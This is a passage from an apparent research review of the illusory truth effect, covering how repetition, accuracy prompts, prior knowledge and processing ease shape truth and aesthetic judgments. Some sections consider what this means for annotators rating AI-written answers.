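The broadest evidence comes from the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, which combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They expressed each truth effect as Hedges' *g*, which scales the effect by the spread of the ratings and corrects for small samples.

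Small studies in this literature tend to report larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished. To correct for this, Ye and colleagues used a regression of this form:

observed *g* = corrected *g* + *b* × (standard error)²

The corrected *g* estimates the effect that a perfectly precise study, with a standard error of zero, would find. It was 0.37 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). Many articles left out figures needed for the calculation, and the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the assumptions made about them. Ye and colleagues caution that the correction is less accurate when studies differ as much as these do.

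To look for moderators, Ye and colleagues sorted the tasks people did in the exposure phase into three kinds: judging whether each statement was true, doing an irrelevant task such as rating how interesting it was, and just reading or listening. They also recorded how long participants had for each statement in both phases.

| Condition | Effect sizes | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure phase: judging truth | 78 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
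| Exposure phase: irrelevant task | 213 | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Exposure phase: passive reading or listening | 73 | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Judgment phase: 5 seconds or less | 29 | 0.42 | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| Judgment phase: own pace | 314 | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| Judgment phase: more than 5 seconds | 19 | 0.27 | −0.02 to 0.56 |

Ye and colleagues still found a difference between judging truth and the other exposure tasks after adjusting for the other features they had coded. Time in the judgment phase had no reliable effect.

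That second result is weak evidence about haste. Few studies set short limits, and a rough calculation from the intervals gives a difference between short limits and self-paced judgments of anywhere from −0.19 to 0.29. The number of such studies is also unclear, because the article's methods section lists 43 effect sizes with short limits and 54 with longer ones, not 29 and 19. When an article did not mention timing, Ye and colleagues assumed that participants had set their own pace. In the published *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that an earlier version of this rule would misclassify the reviewer's own studies. A five-second limit may also not hurry people much, since unpaid participants in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiment took 3.8 seconds per judgment on average.

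A more general problem with comparing studies, which also affects the result for the exposure task, is that studies that ask for early truth judgments may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, the truth effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41), so if researchers mostly used an exposure task with headlines, the task would appear to reduce the effect even if it did nothing. A regression can adjust only for features that someone has coded. Random assignment avoids the problem because the groups differ only by chance before they start the task.

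The two kinds of evidence differ on the effect of warnings. Across studies, telling participants that some statements were false made no reliable difference in either the exposure or the judgment phase. But according to the same reviewer, experiments by Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman found that a warning before the exposure phase reduced the truth effect, while one given only before the judgments did not. Ye and colleagues could not tell from many articles whether participants had been warned, which may have hidden a real difference.

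### Judging truth at first reading

Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, directly tested the effect of the exposure task. They turned well-known facts into false claims, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard", and mixed these with true statements. One group first rated how interesting the statements were, and another rated how true they were. Both groups then rated the truth of these statements and an equal number of new ones. In the fourth experiment, two days passed between the first ratings and the second.

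*An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) repeated the comparison with true and false news headlines. The table gives the truth effect in each group. For Brashier and colleagues, it includes only false claims that contradicted facts participants knew or probably knew, because the protection did not extend to other claims.

| Experiment | Participants | Truth effect after rating interest | Truth effect after judging truth |
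|---|---|---|---|
| Brashier and colleagues, 1 | 103 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
| Brashier and colleagues, 2 | 99 | 10 percentage points | −3 percentage points |
| Brashier and colleagues, 3 | 68 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Brashier and colleagues, 4 (two days later) | 89 | 0.20 | −0.09 |
| Calvillo and Smelter, 1 | 172 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Calvillo and Smelter, 2 | 403 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

(Brashier and colleagues used a six-point scale, except in the second experiment, and Calvillo and Smelter a four-point one.)

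The results are consistent, but the experiments vary in strength. Calvillo and Smelter's first experiment was too small to establish that the two groups differed (*p* = 0.085), but their second found a clear difference (*p* < 0.001). Even in the second, a small truth effect may have remained despite the early truth judgments (*p* = 0.059). The protection was also clearer for false headlines than for true ones, which the researchers had not predicted.

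Extra reading time does not seem to explain the benefit. Judging truth did take longer than rating interest (5.6 seconds against 4.1 in the first experiment by Brashier and colleagues), but participants who judged truth still showed a truth effect for claims they knew nothing about. In the meta-analysis, longer exposure also went with a larger truth effect.

In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) tested much larger samples with claims about products from invented brands. In one experiment, 527 people read 60 claims, some of them labelled as coming from advertising or from a scientific study. After a minute or so of arithmetic, they rated the truth of these claims and 60 new ones. Repeated claims seemed truer, whether advertising made up 20% or 60% of the first set. In the other experiment, 519 people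 rated the truth of each claim at first reading, and the truth effect disappeared at both proportions of advertising.

The proportion of advertising was randomised within each experiment, but people were not randomly assigned to read or judge, because each experiment used only one of those tasks. Both experiments used the same online panel and materials, so some other difference between the samples is an unlikely explanation. The smaller randomised experiments are still the cleaner evidence on the exposure task.

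### Whether people repeat their earlier answers

Judging a statement's truth at first reading could remove the truth effect without making people rely less on processing ease. Someone who remembers calling a claim false ten minutes ago may repeat that answer. If everyone did this, ratings of repeated statements would match the first ratings, and so would resemble ratings of new statements. To reduce the effect from 0.42 to 0.10, as in the meta-analysis, participants would have to repeat about three quarters of their earlier answers and judge the remaining statements as usual.

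The researchers took some precautions against this. Brashier and colleagues told participants not to worry about matching their earlier ratings. Calvillo and Smelter used different scales in the two phases, although a person who has forgotten the number can still remember the verdict. The claims that participants knew nothing about provide better evidence. Participants could have remembered their answers to these claims too, yet the truth effect persisted for such claims in the experiments by Brashier and colleagues.

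Bell and colleagues lean towards the explanation that people remember their earlier verdicts. They also considered whether judging truth makes people notice how doubtful the whole set of claims is, so that having met a claim there stops counting in its favour. If so, a set full of advertising should have lowered the ratings of repeated claims compared with new ones, but it did not reliably do so. Bell and colleagues also point out that people who had judged the claims still rated those from advertising slightly lower afterwards (*p* = 0.033), as if they remembered their doubts. But people who had only read the claims showed almost the same difference (*p* = 0.052), so the difference is little evidence of an effect of judging.

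In *When Repetition Fails to Increase Perceived Truth*, Isenbart and Nadarevic tested the role of remembered answers. After making early truth judgments, participants rated repeated statements as *less* true than new ones in every condition. They tended to stick to their earlier ratings, but this did not explain the reversal of the truth effect. Repeating old answers can reduce the effect to zero, but something else must make it negative.

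More than one process may be involved. People who judge a claim about leopards retrieve what they know about cheetahs, and they may remember it when they see the claim again. Nobody could have known anything about Bell's invented brands, so it is more plausible that people remembered their earlier verdicts on those claims.

People's memory of their verdicts should also fade, and in at least one case the protection against the truth effect faded too. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2014), in *Initial judgment task and delay of the final validity-rating task*, found no truth effect ten minutes after people first judged the statements, but found one after a week. Ye and colleagues say the protection wears off after about two days, but Brashier and colleagues still found it at that point in their fourth experiment. They tested claims that people could correct from memory, and the protection may last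 longer for these than for obscure trivia.

### A hurried answer and a free revision

People can also deliberate after giving an answer. The two-response method measures the effect of this deliberation by collecting a fast answer and then a considered one from the same person. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, applied it to political headlines with 1,012 workers from the online platform Mechanical Turk. Each person judged 16 headlines, half true and half false, with equal numbers favouring each major US party.

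About 600 of the workers gave two answers. For the first, they memorised a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid and had seven seconds, the average reading time in a pretest, to say whether a headline described a real event accurately. They then saw the headline again, with no pattern to remember and no time limit, and gave a final answer. The other 400 or so answered once, at their own pace.

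Revising their answers made people less likely to believe false headlines but barely changed their belief in true ones. The log-odds of calling a headline accurate fell by 0.38 for false headlines and by 0.02 for true ones, assuming that the regression's baseline is hurried answers to false headlines, which fits the results as Bago and colleagues describe them. A false headline that 30% of people believed at first would then be believed by about 23%, while a true one that 60% believed would stay at about 60%. In the choice model, discrimination rose from 1.56 to 1.92, and people became slightly more inclined to answer "no".

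A pretest of 623 people with politically neutral headlines gave a similar result. Revising their answers did not change people's partisan bias, as expected if they used the extra time to look for mistakes rather than to defend their side.

Before giving their final answer, people reread the headline, had more time and no longer had to do the memory task, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes helped. People who answered only once, at their own pace, also told true headlines from false ones better than people giving hurried first answers, so rereading is not the whole explanation. This second comparison was unplanned, and it still does not separate the effects of time pressure and memory load.

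Some participants also seem to have stayed close to their hurried first answer even when they had time to change it. For headlines that were neutral or went against a participant's politics, final answers separated true from false less well than the answers of people who had responded only once. There was no such difference for headlines that suited a participant's politics.

Bago and colleagues measured accuracy, not reliance on processing ease, and did not vary that ease by showing participants some headlines beforehand or making some easier to read. The second showing repeated each headline, which would normally make it seem truer, but participants had just judged its accuracy, which tends to remove the effect of repetition.

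An experimenter could test whether revision reduces reliance on ease by having people first read half of the headlines for another purpose, then give a hurried and then a final answer to every headline. A smaller truth effect in the final answers than in the hurried ones, measured in log-odds, would mean the ease weight had fallen. If the truth effect stayed the same while discrimination rose as it did here, the ratio of ease weight to quality weight would still fall by about a fifth.

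### Judges who read each text once

A preference annotator usually reads an output for the first time while judging it, so there is no earlier exposure during which they could focus on accuracy. Typical wording also feels easy largely because of the annotator's years of other reading, and an instruction to focus on accuracy comes too late to change how they did that reading.

The instruction could still help with claims that come up repeatedly during a session. If several outputs make the same false claim, an annotator who checks it the first time may be less inclined to believe it the fifth time. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, report a benefit of this kind among people who review online content for a living, which is closer to annotation than students rating trivia.

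The two-response results also give some reason to let annotators finish checking before they choose. Letting them choose quickly and then revise may be worse than asking for a single unhurried answer, because they can become attached to their first choice. But the gain that Bago and colleagues found came from rejecting false headlines. When two outputs are equally accurate and one is just easier to read, annotators who look again have no error to find, and they may prefer the easier text as strongly as before.

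## Domain knowledge and expertise

In experiments by Brashier and colleagues, judging truth at first reading protected people only from claims they could correct from memory. That result fits an old belief about the truth effect, that ease misleads only people who don't know the answer. The belief is plausible, since someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean doesn't need to rely on a feeling about it. Hasher and colleagues chose obscure statements for the first experiment in 1977, and most later researchers did the same, so their experiments could not test this belief. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues still treated uncertainty as a condition for the effect.

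### Known falsehoods

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) tested whether knowledge protects people from illusory truth. They ran two experiments that mixed statements most people could judge with statements few could. The second experiment used 176 statements, half of them true. According to published general-knowledge norms, participants were likely to know the facts behind half of the statements ("The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth") and unlikely to know those behind the rest ("Billy the Kid's last name is Garrett", which is false).

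Norms describe the average person, so the first experiment also tested what each participant knew. After rating the statements for truth, participants saw the true and false versions of each one and had to pick the correct version. Whether knowledge was measured by the norms or by this test, repetition made statements seem truer even when people knew better. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues called this knowledge neglect, a failure to use stored knowledge when a claim is easy to process.

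*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Shechter and Klauer, 2025) questions how well participants knew the "known" falsehoods. A falsehood could count as known even if only 60% of the norming sample had answered correctly. The check of each participant's knowledge was also easier than the truth ratings, because seeing "Pacific" next to "Atlantic" helps a person recognise the right answer. Someone could pass the check and still have failed to retrieve the fact when the false version appeared alone. Repetition might then have misled people mainly when their knowledge did not come to mind.

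### Two possible orders of events

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues compared two multinomial processing tree models to find out how ease and knowledge combine. Such a model divides a judgment into steps that either happen or don't, and gives each step a probability. *K* is the probability of retrieving the relevant fact, *F* of relying on ease, and *G* of guessing "true" when neither helps.

```
Knowledge first
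├─ retrieves the fact (K) → correct answer
└─ does not (1 − K)
   ├─ relies on ease (F) → "true"
   └─ does not (1 − F) → guesses "true" (G) or "false" (1 − G)

Ease first
├─ relies on ease (F) → "true"
└─ does not (1 − F)
   ├─ retrieves the fact (K) → correct answer
   └─ does not (1 − K) → guesses "true" (G) or "false" (1 − G)
```

The technical names are the knowledge-conditional and the fluency-conditional model. Multiplying along each branch and adding up the branches that end in "true" gives the chance of believing a false statement:

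Knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

Ease first: P("true") = *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

Suppose *G* is 0.5, *K* is 0.8 for known statements and 0 for unknown ones, and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows how often people would answer "true" to new and repeated statements.

| Statement | Knowledge first: new / repeated | Truth effect | Ease first: new / repeated | Truth effect |
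|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 55% / 65% | 10 points | 55% / 65% | 10 points |
| Known and true | 91% / 93% | 2 points | 91% / 93% | 2 points |
| Known and false | 11% / 13% | 2 points | 19% / 37% | 18 points |

The models' predictions differ only for known falsehoods. People have no knowledge to consult about unknown statements, and for known truths both ease and knowledge lead them to answer "true". For known falsehoods, ease favors "true" while knowledge favors "false". In the ease-first model, repetition therefore harms judgments of known falsehoods more than judgments of obscure claims.

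When Fazio, Brashier and colleagues fitted both models to the pooled answers from their second experiment, the ease-first model described the data adequately and the knowledge-first model did not. In *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, Gronau, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the answers of 39 participants from that experiment, allowing *K*, *F* and *G* to vary between participants. The result strongly supported the original conclusion. The data were at least 10⁴² times as likely under the ease-first model as under the knowledge-first model, and changing one prior assumption lowered that figure only to about 10⁴¹.

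That Bayes factor is less impressive than it looks. Each answer was on average about 1.4% more likely under the ease-first model than under the other, and this small advantage compounds over 39 × 176 (nearly 7,000) judgments. The Bayes factor also compares only these two models, which both assume that people retrieve the relevant fact equally often for true and false statements. Much of the later argument concerns that assumption.

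### Whether falsehoods are harder to check

Shechter and Klauer give two reasons why knowledge might help less with false sentences than with true ones. First, a true sentence, such as "Nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day," closely matches the fact in memory, so it is a better cue for retrieving that fact than the false version, which says they sleep during the night. Second, even if the fact comes to mind, the reader still has to notice that it contradicts the false sentence.

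A lower *K* for falsehoods can produce results that resemble the ease-first pattern. If *K* in the example above stays at 0.8 for known truths but is 0.4 for known falsehoods, repetition in the knowledge-first model raises belief in the falsehoods from 33% to 39%. This is three times the increase for truths, even though ease never overrides a fact that the person has retrieved.

Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *Multinomial Models of the Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, reached a similar conclusion by considering discrimination. If *K* is the same for true and false statements, repetition is a pure response bias in the knowledge-first model. In the table, people accept known truths 80 percentage points more often than known falsehoods, with or without repetition. In the ease-first model, this gap shrinks from 72 points to 56 with repetition, because people who go by ease ignore what they know.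 Schmidt and Heck ran three experiments in which they varied the share of true statements in the judgment phase to change how readily people answered "true". The results suggested that repetition reduces discrimination, but they could not reject the response-bias account once they allowed *K* to differ between true and false statements.

Shechter and Klauer therefore built a knowledge-first model with a lower *K* for falsehoods. They also merged ease and guessing into one quantity, because the original model could not be used to estimate them separately (*F* = 0.3 with *G* = 0.5 predicts the same answers as *F* = 0.5 with *G* = 0.3). They fitted the revised models to seven published data sets, including both experiments from 2015, and neither model was better overall. Data from a study with children favoured the ease-first model, and data from a study with five levels of knowledge favoured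 the knowledge-first model.

### Falsehoods that nobody should believe

To distinguish between the models, Shechter and Klauer needed falsehoods that participants would confidently reject. In their first experiment, 198 online workers rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged these and 60 new ones. A third of the statements were true, a third were plausible falsehoods, and a third were falsehoods that pretest participants had found highly implausible.

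The standardised truth effect was 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and a small but reliable 0.17 for implausible ones (*p* = 0.021). The ease-first model predicts that strongly known falsehoods gain a lot from repetition. It fitted the data poorly, even when Shechter and Klauer let implausible falsehoods have their own level of ease and their own boost from repetition. The revised knowledge-first model fitted well.

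Implausible statements may differ from ordinary ones in more than how well people know the answer, so the second experiment kept the statements the same and varied what participants had in mind. Before each judgment, 126 students in Freiburg read a helpful or unhelpful cue. For "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", the helpful cue was that helicopters require fuel while gliders do not. Unhelpful cues concerned unrelated topics, such as the inventor of the steam engine.

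Helpful cues made participants much better at telling true statements from false ones but did not reliably change the truth effect. This fits poorly with the knowledge-first model, in which the effect shrinks in proportion to 1 − *K*, though the experiment may have been too small to detect the change. Repetition also helped true statements more than false ones (standardised effects of 0.50 and 0.14), whereas both models predict the reverse. The knowledge-first model fit the data better than the other model, but it still did not fit well (*p* = 0.001). The helpful cues also nearly gave away the answers, so the result may be weak evidence about facts that people must recall unaided.

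The two experiments are better evidence against the ease-first model than for the knowledge-first one. They undermine the claim that ease routinely decides a judgment before a person consults any knowledge. But repetition raised belief even in the implausible falsehoods, so the experiments do not support the old belief that knowledge gives complete protection.

### When ease and knowledge add up

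Each of these models lets one influence block the other. The two may instead add together, as in the choice model with its quality and ease weights. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements*, proposed that repetition shifts every statement equally towards "true" on an internal scale of plausibility. Like a constant ease weight, this shift changes fewer answers when nearly everyone already accepts or rejects the statement.

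They tested the idea with 500 participants and 80 statements ranging from highly implausible to highly plausible. The truth effect averaged about 4 percentage points and was largest for ambiguous statements, as a constant push implies. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, point out that the original test checked only where the effect peaked, and that a rival model could also have passed it. They wrote the proposal as an equation:

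P("true") = Φ(*b* + *r*)

Φ converts a position on the internal scale into a probability, using the bell curve. Here *b* is the statement's baseline plausibility and *r* is the shift due to repetition, which is zero for new statements. Aktepe and Heck's estimate for the 2019 data corresponds to an *r* of about 0.14. The table shows this estimate applied to statements that differ in how many people believe them at first.

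| New statement called true | Repeated statement called true | Truth effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.4 points |
| 5% | 6.6% | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 55.4% | 5.4 points |
| 90% | 92.2% | 2.2 points |

Aktepe and Heck compared this model, in which repetition has a constant effect, with versions in which the effect is largest for plausible, implausible or middling statements. The constant-effect model clearly performed best on the 2019 data, which were 56 times less likely under the next-best model, where the effect was largest for middling statements. It also performed best on a second data set, in which repetition had a larger effect overall.

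This changes how to interpret the smaller truth effect that Nadarevic and colleagues found for easy statements. People who know the answer may rely on ease as much as anyone, but their knowledge keeps a small push from changing most of their judgments. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* applies the same reasoning to an earlier study by Béna and colleagues, in which repetition increased belief in conspiracy theories less than belief in trivia. Participants found the conspiracy theories less plausible before any repetition, so the effect could have been smaller even if repetition gave both kinds of statement an equal push. A fair comparison would use conspiracy theories and trivia that people find equally plausible when new.

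Aktepe and Heck acknowledge that whether the push is constant depends partly on the scale used. In log-odds, the scale of the choice model, the push in the table is about 0.22 for a statement that half of people believe and 0.29 for one that 5% believe. The data do not show which scale better matches people's mental processes.

A constant push might also explain the smaller effect for implausible falsehoods in Shechter and Klauer's first experiment, but they did not fit a model of that kind. Ye and colleagues note that some studies find no truth effect for extremely implausible statements. A constant push would help explain this, because few experiments could detect a rise from 1% to 1.4%. Their meta-analysis can't settle how much knowledge matters, because they did not code prior knowledge as a moderator.

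### Knowing about the claim itself

Knowing that a particular claim is false seems to protect against the truth effect better than knowing the relevant fact, perhaps because the reader doesn't have to find the fact and compare it with the claim. Ye and colleagues found an average truth effect of 0.43 when the exposure phase gave no indication of whether statements were true. When participants received some sign that a statement was false, repeated statements seemed slightly less true than new ones (−0.18, 95% interval −0.33 to −0.03).

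The form of the sign seems to matter. The largest reversal came from feedback at the end of the exposure phase (−1.12), while labels attached to statements made little difference (0.04). These figures rest on seven and five effect sizes respectively and don't adjust for other differences between the studies. A sign that a claim is false also helps only if people remember it, as Begg and colleagues' experiment with a lying source showed.

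This suggests that an annotator who knows the subject still has to notice that something in an answer is wrong, while one who has a list of the answer's errors does not.

### Expert readers

Expertise involves more than knowing facts. A pharmacist reading two AI-written answers about a drug may know the correct dose (a high *K*), but also knows to check the dose and may have different ideas from a lay reader about what makes an answer good. Because of knowledge neglect, however, an expert rating tone or helpfulness may miss an error they would have caught if asked whether the answer was true.

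Reviews disagree about whether generally knowledgeable people are less susceptible to repetition. Aktepe and Heck cite work by Pennycook and colleagues as evidence that they are, while Ye and colleagues list knowledge among the personal characteristics that have little influence on the truth effect. General knowledge is a poor measure of expertise, because a person who does well on a broad quiz may know nothing about drug doses.

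Experts and non-experts may find different texts easy. Someone who has read thousands of clinical reports may process a sentence full of technical terms faster than a plain paraphrase, whereas most crowdworkers would find the paraphrase easier. Suppose two answers are equally good and both readers have an ease weight of 0.5. If the plain answer is one unit easier for the crowdworker and half a unit harder for the expert, the crowdworker chooses it 62% of the time and the expert 44%. The expert seems to resist easy text, although both readers rely on ease equally.

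A finding that experts and crowdworkers prefer different AI-written texts is not evidence that experts rely less on processing ease. Experts may detect more errors, which would increase the weight they give to quality without changing the weight they give to ease. Agreement among experts would not settle whether they rely less on ease, because they may share a typicality bias towards the usual style of their field.

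An experimenter could isolate the effect of reading ease by writing two versions of each answer, with the same claims and errors but one easier to read, and comparing how often experts and lay readers choose the easier version. Pairs in which only one version contains an error would show how well each group detects mistakes. Experimenters cannot randomly assign expertise, but they could ask chemists and lawyers to judge texts from both fields. Each person would then be an expert in one field and a lay reader in the other, which helps separate the effects of expertise from those of education or conscientiousness.

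Participants would also have to rate how easy each version felt, because rewriting a text does not guarantee a difference in ease that affects judgment. In Schmidt's doctoral thesis, *The Repetition-Based Truth Effect* (2025), repetition made statements seem truer, but in the first two experiments simpler sentence structure did not. To explain this, Schmidt had to add the assumption that people discount ease from sentence structure when they judge truth. If they do, studies of repetition may overstate how much smooth writing makes an answer seem true, to both experts and lay readers.

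## Judgments of liking under quick and careful processing

Most of the experiments described so far asked people whether statements were true. An annotator who calls one text better than another, however, may mean that it is more accurate, more useful or more enjoyable to read. Extra time can help someone remember a fact that corrects a mistaken belief about the length of a river, but if a person enjoys a text because it reads smoothly, there is no mistake to correct.

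Psychologists disagree about whether processing ease affects judgments of truth and liking in the same way. Schwarz (2023) argues that people draw on the same feeling of ease for both, so what seems true is also likely to seem beautiful, even if the ease has an incidental cause. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, argue that people rely mainly on the kind of ease that seems relevant to the judgment. In their first experiment, 264 online workers saw trivia statements in strong or weak print contrast. Some statements paraphrased claims they had read earlier. One group judged the statements' truth and another their aesthetic appeal. Across two experiments, repeated content had the stronger effect on judged truth, while print contrast had the stronger effect on aesthetic appeal. The finding that deadlines leave the effect of repetition on judged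 truth unchanged may therefore not extend to liking.

### The Pleasure-Interest Model

Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman proposed in 2004 that the more easily people process an object, the more positive their aesthetic response. This fits the common preference for symmetrical and familiar things, but people also like some things that are new or complex. Graf and Landwehr (2015), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics*, developed the Pleasure-Interest Model to explain both findings.

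In the model, a person first processes an object automatically, with little effort, and notices how easy the processing is only if it is easier or harder than expected. Unexpected ease feels good and unexpected difficulty feels bad. A person who processes the object no further attributes the feeling to the object and finds it pleasing or displeasing.

Whether the person goes on to examine the object depends on how easy it is to process and how much they want to learn about it. Difficulty is a sign that the object needs more effort, while ease suggests that it doesn't. Graf and Landwehr call the desire to learn more about an object the need for cognitive enrichment, and it varies between people and situations. Someone with a strong enough need may study even an object that is easy to process.

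During careful processing, people notice whether an object is becoming easier to understand. If it is, they find it interesting, at least while there seems to be more to discover.

| How the person processes the object | What he or she experiences | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Quickly | Easier than expected | Pleasure |
| Quickly | Harder than expected | Displeasure |
| Carefully | Difficulty falls | Interest |
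| Carefully | Difficulty stays high | Confusion |
| Carefully | Easy throughout | Boredom |

Graf and Landwehr cite a finding about liking as evidence for the role of expectations. After Japanese characters flashed by too briefly for people to notice, people later found them more attractive, but only when they rated them alongside new ones. This parallels the mixed-list result that Dechêne and colleagues found for truth.

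### What the model predicts about haste

Careful processing takes working memory and, usually, time. Graf and Landwehr assume that people are normally able to process an object carefully and need only the motivation. A deadline or a second task could remove that ability, leaving people with their first response, which favours objects that are easy to process. With more time, people could come to like the harder object more if they want to understand it and make progress in doing so.

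The heuristic-systematic account predicts that careful thought makes ease matter less, whereas in the Pleasure-Interest Model careful thought can strengthen or reverse the preference for an easier text, depending on whether working through the harder one leaves it confusing or makes it interesting. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two texts are equally good but one is easier to read. If a hurried reader's pleasure in the easier text adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing it, the reader picks it 62% of the time. An unhurried reader still feels that pleasure, but if working through the harder text creates interest worth 0.8 in its favour, the reader picks the easier text only 43% of the time. If the harder text instead stays confusing and this counts against it by 0.3, the reader picks the easier text 69% of the time.

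### Pictures with and without a title

Graf and Landwehr (2017), in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest*, tested the model with 424 online workers. From 458 abstract digital pictures, they chose three that pretest participants had found hard to think about, three of medium difficulty and three easy ones. Everyone first rated how easy each picture was. The "automatic" group then rated the pictures by gut feeling, while the "controlled" group had to write down a suitable title for each picture before rating it. About half of each group rated how pleasing the pictures were, and the rest rated how interesting they were. Finally, everyone rated the ease of each picture again.

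Both groups got more pleasure from easier pictures, but the effect was smaller among people who wrote titles. A rough calculation from the test statistics suggests that ease explained about a third of the relevant variation in pleasure, and the interaction with processing style only about 2% (*p* about 0.01). The link between people's own ratings of ease and their pleasure did not differ reliably between the groups, but the remaining effect of the pictures' pretested ease was weaker among those who wrote titles. The result gives some support to the idea that careful processing reduces the appeal of easy things, but it does not establish that people gave less weight to the ease they felt.

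The results for interest were less favourable to the model. Writing titles made the pictures more interesting overall, but average interest did not vary reliably with ease (*p* = 0.073), and the effect of writing titles did not depend on a picture's difficulty (*p* = 0.41). Graf and Landwehr think two influences cancelled out, because ease makes a picture appealing while overcoming difficulty makes it interesting. In support, they found that hard pictures became easier by more than easy ones did, and that people were more interested in pictures that had become easier for them.

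But people gave their final ratings of ease after rating their interest, so they may have found some pictures easier because they were interested in them. Hard pictures also had more room to become easier. Writing a title increased ease by about the same amount for hard, medium and easy pictures (*p* = 0.99 for the interaction).

The study provides little evidence about haste, because nobody had a deadline. People in the "automatic" group who rated pleasure had already looked at every picture once, and they reported thinking about the pictures fairly thoroughly, averaging 4.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.9 among those who wrote titles.

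### Chairs in the park

In the second study, Graf and Landwehr asked 502 people how attractive they found products. Typical designs served as the items that were easy to process, and unusual designs as the hard ones. To encourage careful processing without instructions, they showed some products against an odd background, for example placing a chair in a park instead of next to a wardrobe.

People found typical chairs and lamps more pleasing and more attractive on average, and unusual ones more interesting. The odd background reduced the advantage of typical designs in attractiveness and made unusual ones more interesting. Pleasure predicted attractiveness more strongly than interest did. When the analysis included both, only pleasure reliably accounted for the effect of typicality.

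This pattern fits the model, but Graf and Landwehr did not check whether people thought more carefully about products on odd backgrounds. The backgrounds may also have affected judgments by making the whole scene harder to take in, as when an ordinary living-room chair appears in a park.

Graf and Landwehr also dropped a third product, bicycles, after seeing the results. People preferred the unusual bicycles on every measure and against both backgrounds. They suggest that the typical bicycles may have looked less practical, leading people to judge them by function instead of appearance. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results went against the expected preference for typical designs.

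### Consoli's criticism and Graf's reply

Consoli (2017), in *Commentary*, objects that the studies do not separate pleasure from interest. Consoli favours the view that interest comes before understanding, when someone expects to make sense of something, and that pleasure follows success. Working through a difficult picture should then produce pleasure too. Consoli points out that the people who wrote titles found the pictures more pleasing, which conflicts with a strong version of the model in which only quick processing produces pleasure. The result would fit a weaker version in which quick processing is enough for pleasure but interest needs careful processing.

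Consoli also criticises the measures. The questions about ease referred to "the process of thinking about this picture", which seems to concern the picture's meaning more than how easily people could see it. Ratings of pleasure don't show whether a person was reporting an immediate feeling or a considered judgment.

Graf (2018), in *Response*, replies that people cannot judge whether something is interesting until they have engaged with it, so interest must reflect the experience of making progress. In a further analysis, Graf found that a fall in difficulty did help explain pleasure, though only weakly and less so among people who wrote titles. Graf takes this as support for distinguishing pleasure from interest.

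The weaker version seems easier to defend. It still allows careful processing to make hard-to-process objects more appealing, whether people call the result pleasure or interest. But it gives less reason to expect that thinking longer would make someone dislike an easy-to-process object, since careful processing can also make that object more pleasing.

### Complex art and the search for meaning

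In *The Effects of Stimulus Complexity and Conceptual Fluency on Aesthetic Judgments*, Ball, Threadgold and colleagues (2018) tested whether people like complex art more than simple art when they can make sense of it. Sixty-six online participants rated the beauty and creativity of 30 abstract paintings on 100-point scales. Other people had already rated how complex and how meaningful the paintings were.

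| Rated meaningfulness | Beauty, complex paintings | Beauty, simple paintings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 47.2 | 44.1 | 3.1 |
| 30 to 40 | 39.6 | 40.6 | −1.0 |
| 40 to 50 | 54.9 | 46.5 | 8.4 |
| 50 to 60 | 57.9 | 48.6 | 9.3 |
| Above 60 | 70.2 | 56.7 | 13.5 |

Complex paintings seemed reliably more beautiful only at the three higher levels of meaning, as Ball and colleagues had predicted. Creativity ratings stayed close to 50 throughout.

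The beauty ratings are consistent with the idea that people enjoy difficulty they can resolve, but there are other explanations. Each average comes from only three paintings. The more meaningful paintings mostly showed animals, birds, landscapes or people, while the less meaningful ones mostly showed patterns and shapes. People may prefer a detailed bird to a plain one. Ball and colleagues did not vary viewing time or measure how carefully people looked, so the experiment does not show that the preference depends on careful processing.

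Husselman, Filho and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation*, came closer to testing the role of time. Sixteen people looked at each of 27 photographs of street art for six seconds and rated it, then looked for another ten seconds and rated it again. The photographs ranged from simple with little meaning to complex with more meaning. If people need time to turn initial difficulty into liking, the extra ten seconds should have raised the ratings of the complex photographs most.

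People already preferred the complex photographs after six seconds, and they liked all the photographs more after the second look. The extra time made the photographs seem more meaningful, especially the complex ones, but the increase in liking did not depend on complexity (*p* = 0.75). This is a problem for the idea that finding meaning makes difficult art more appealing.

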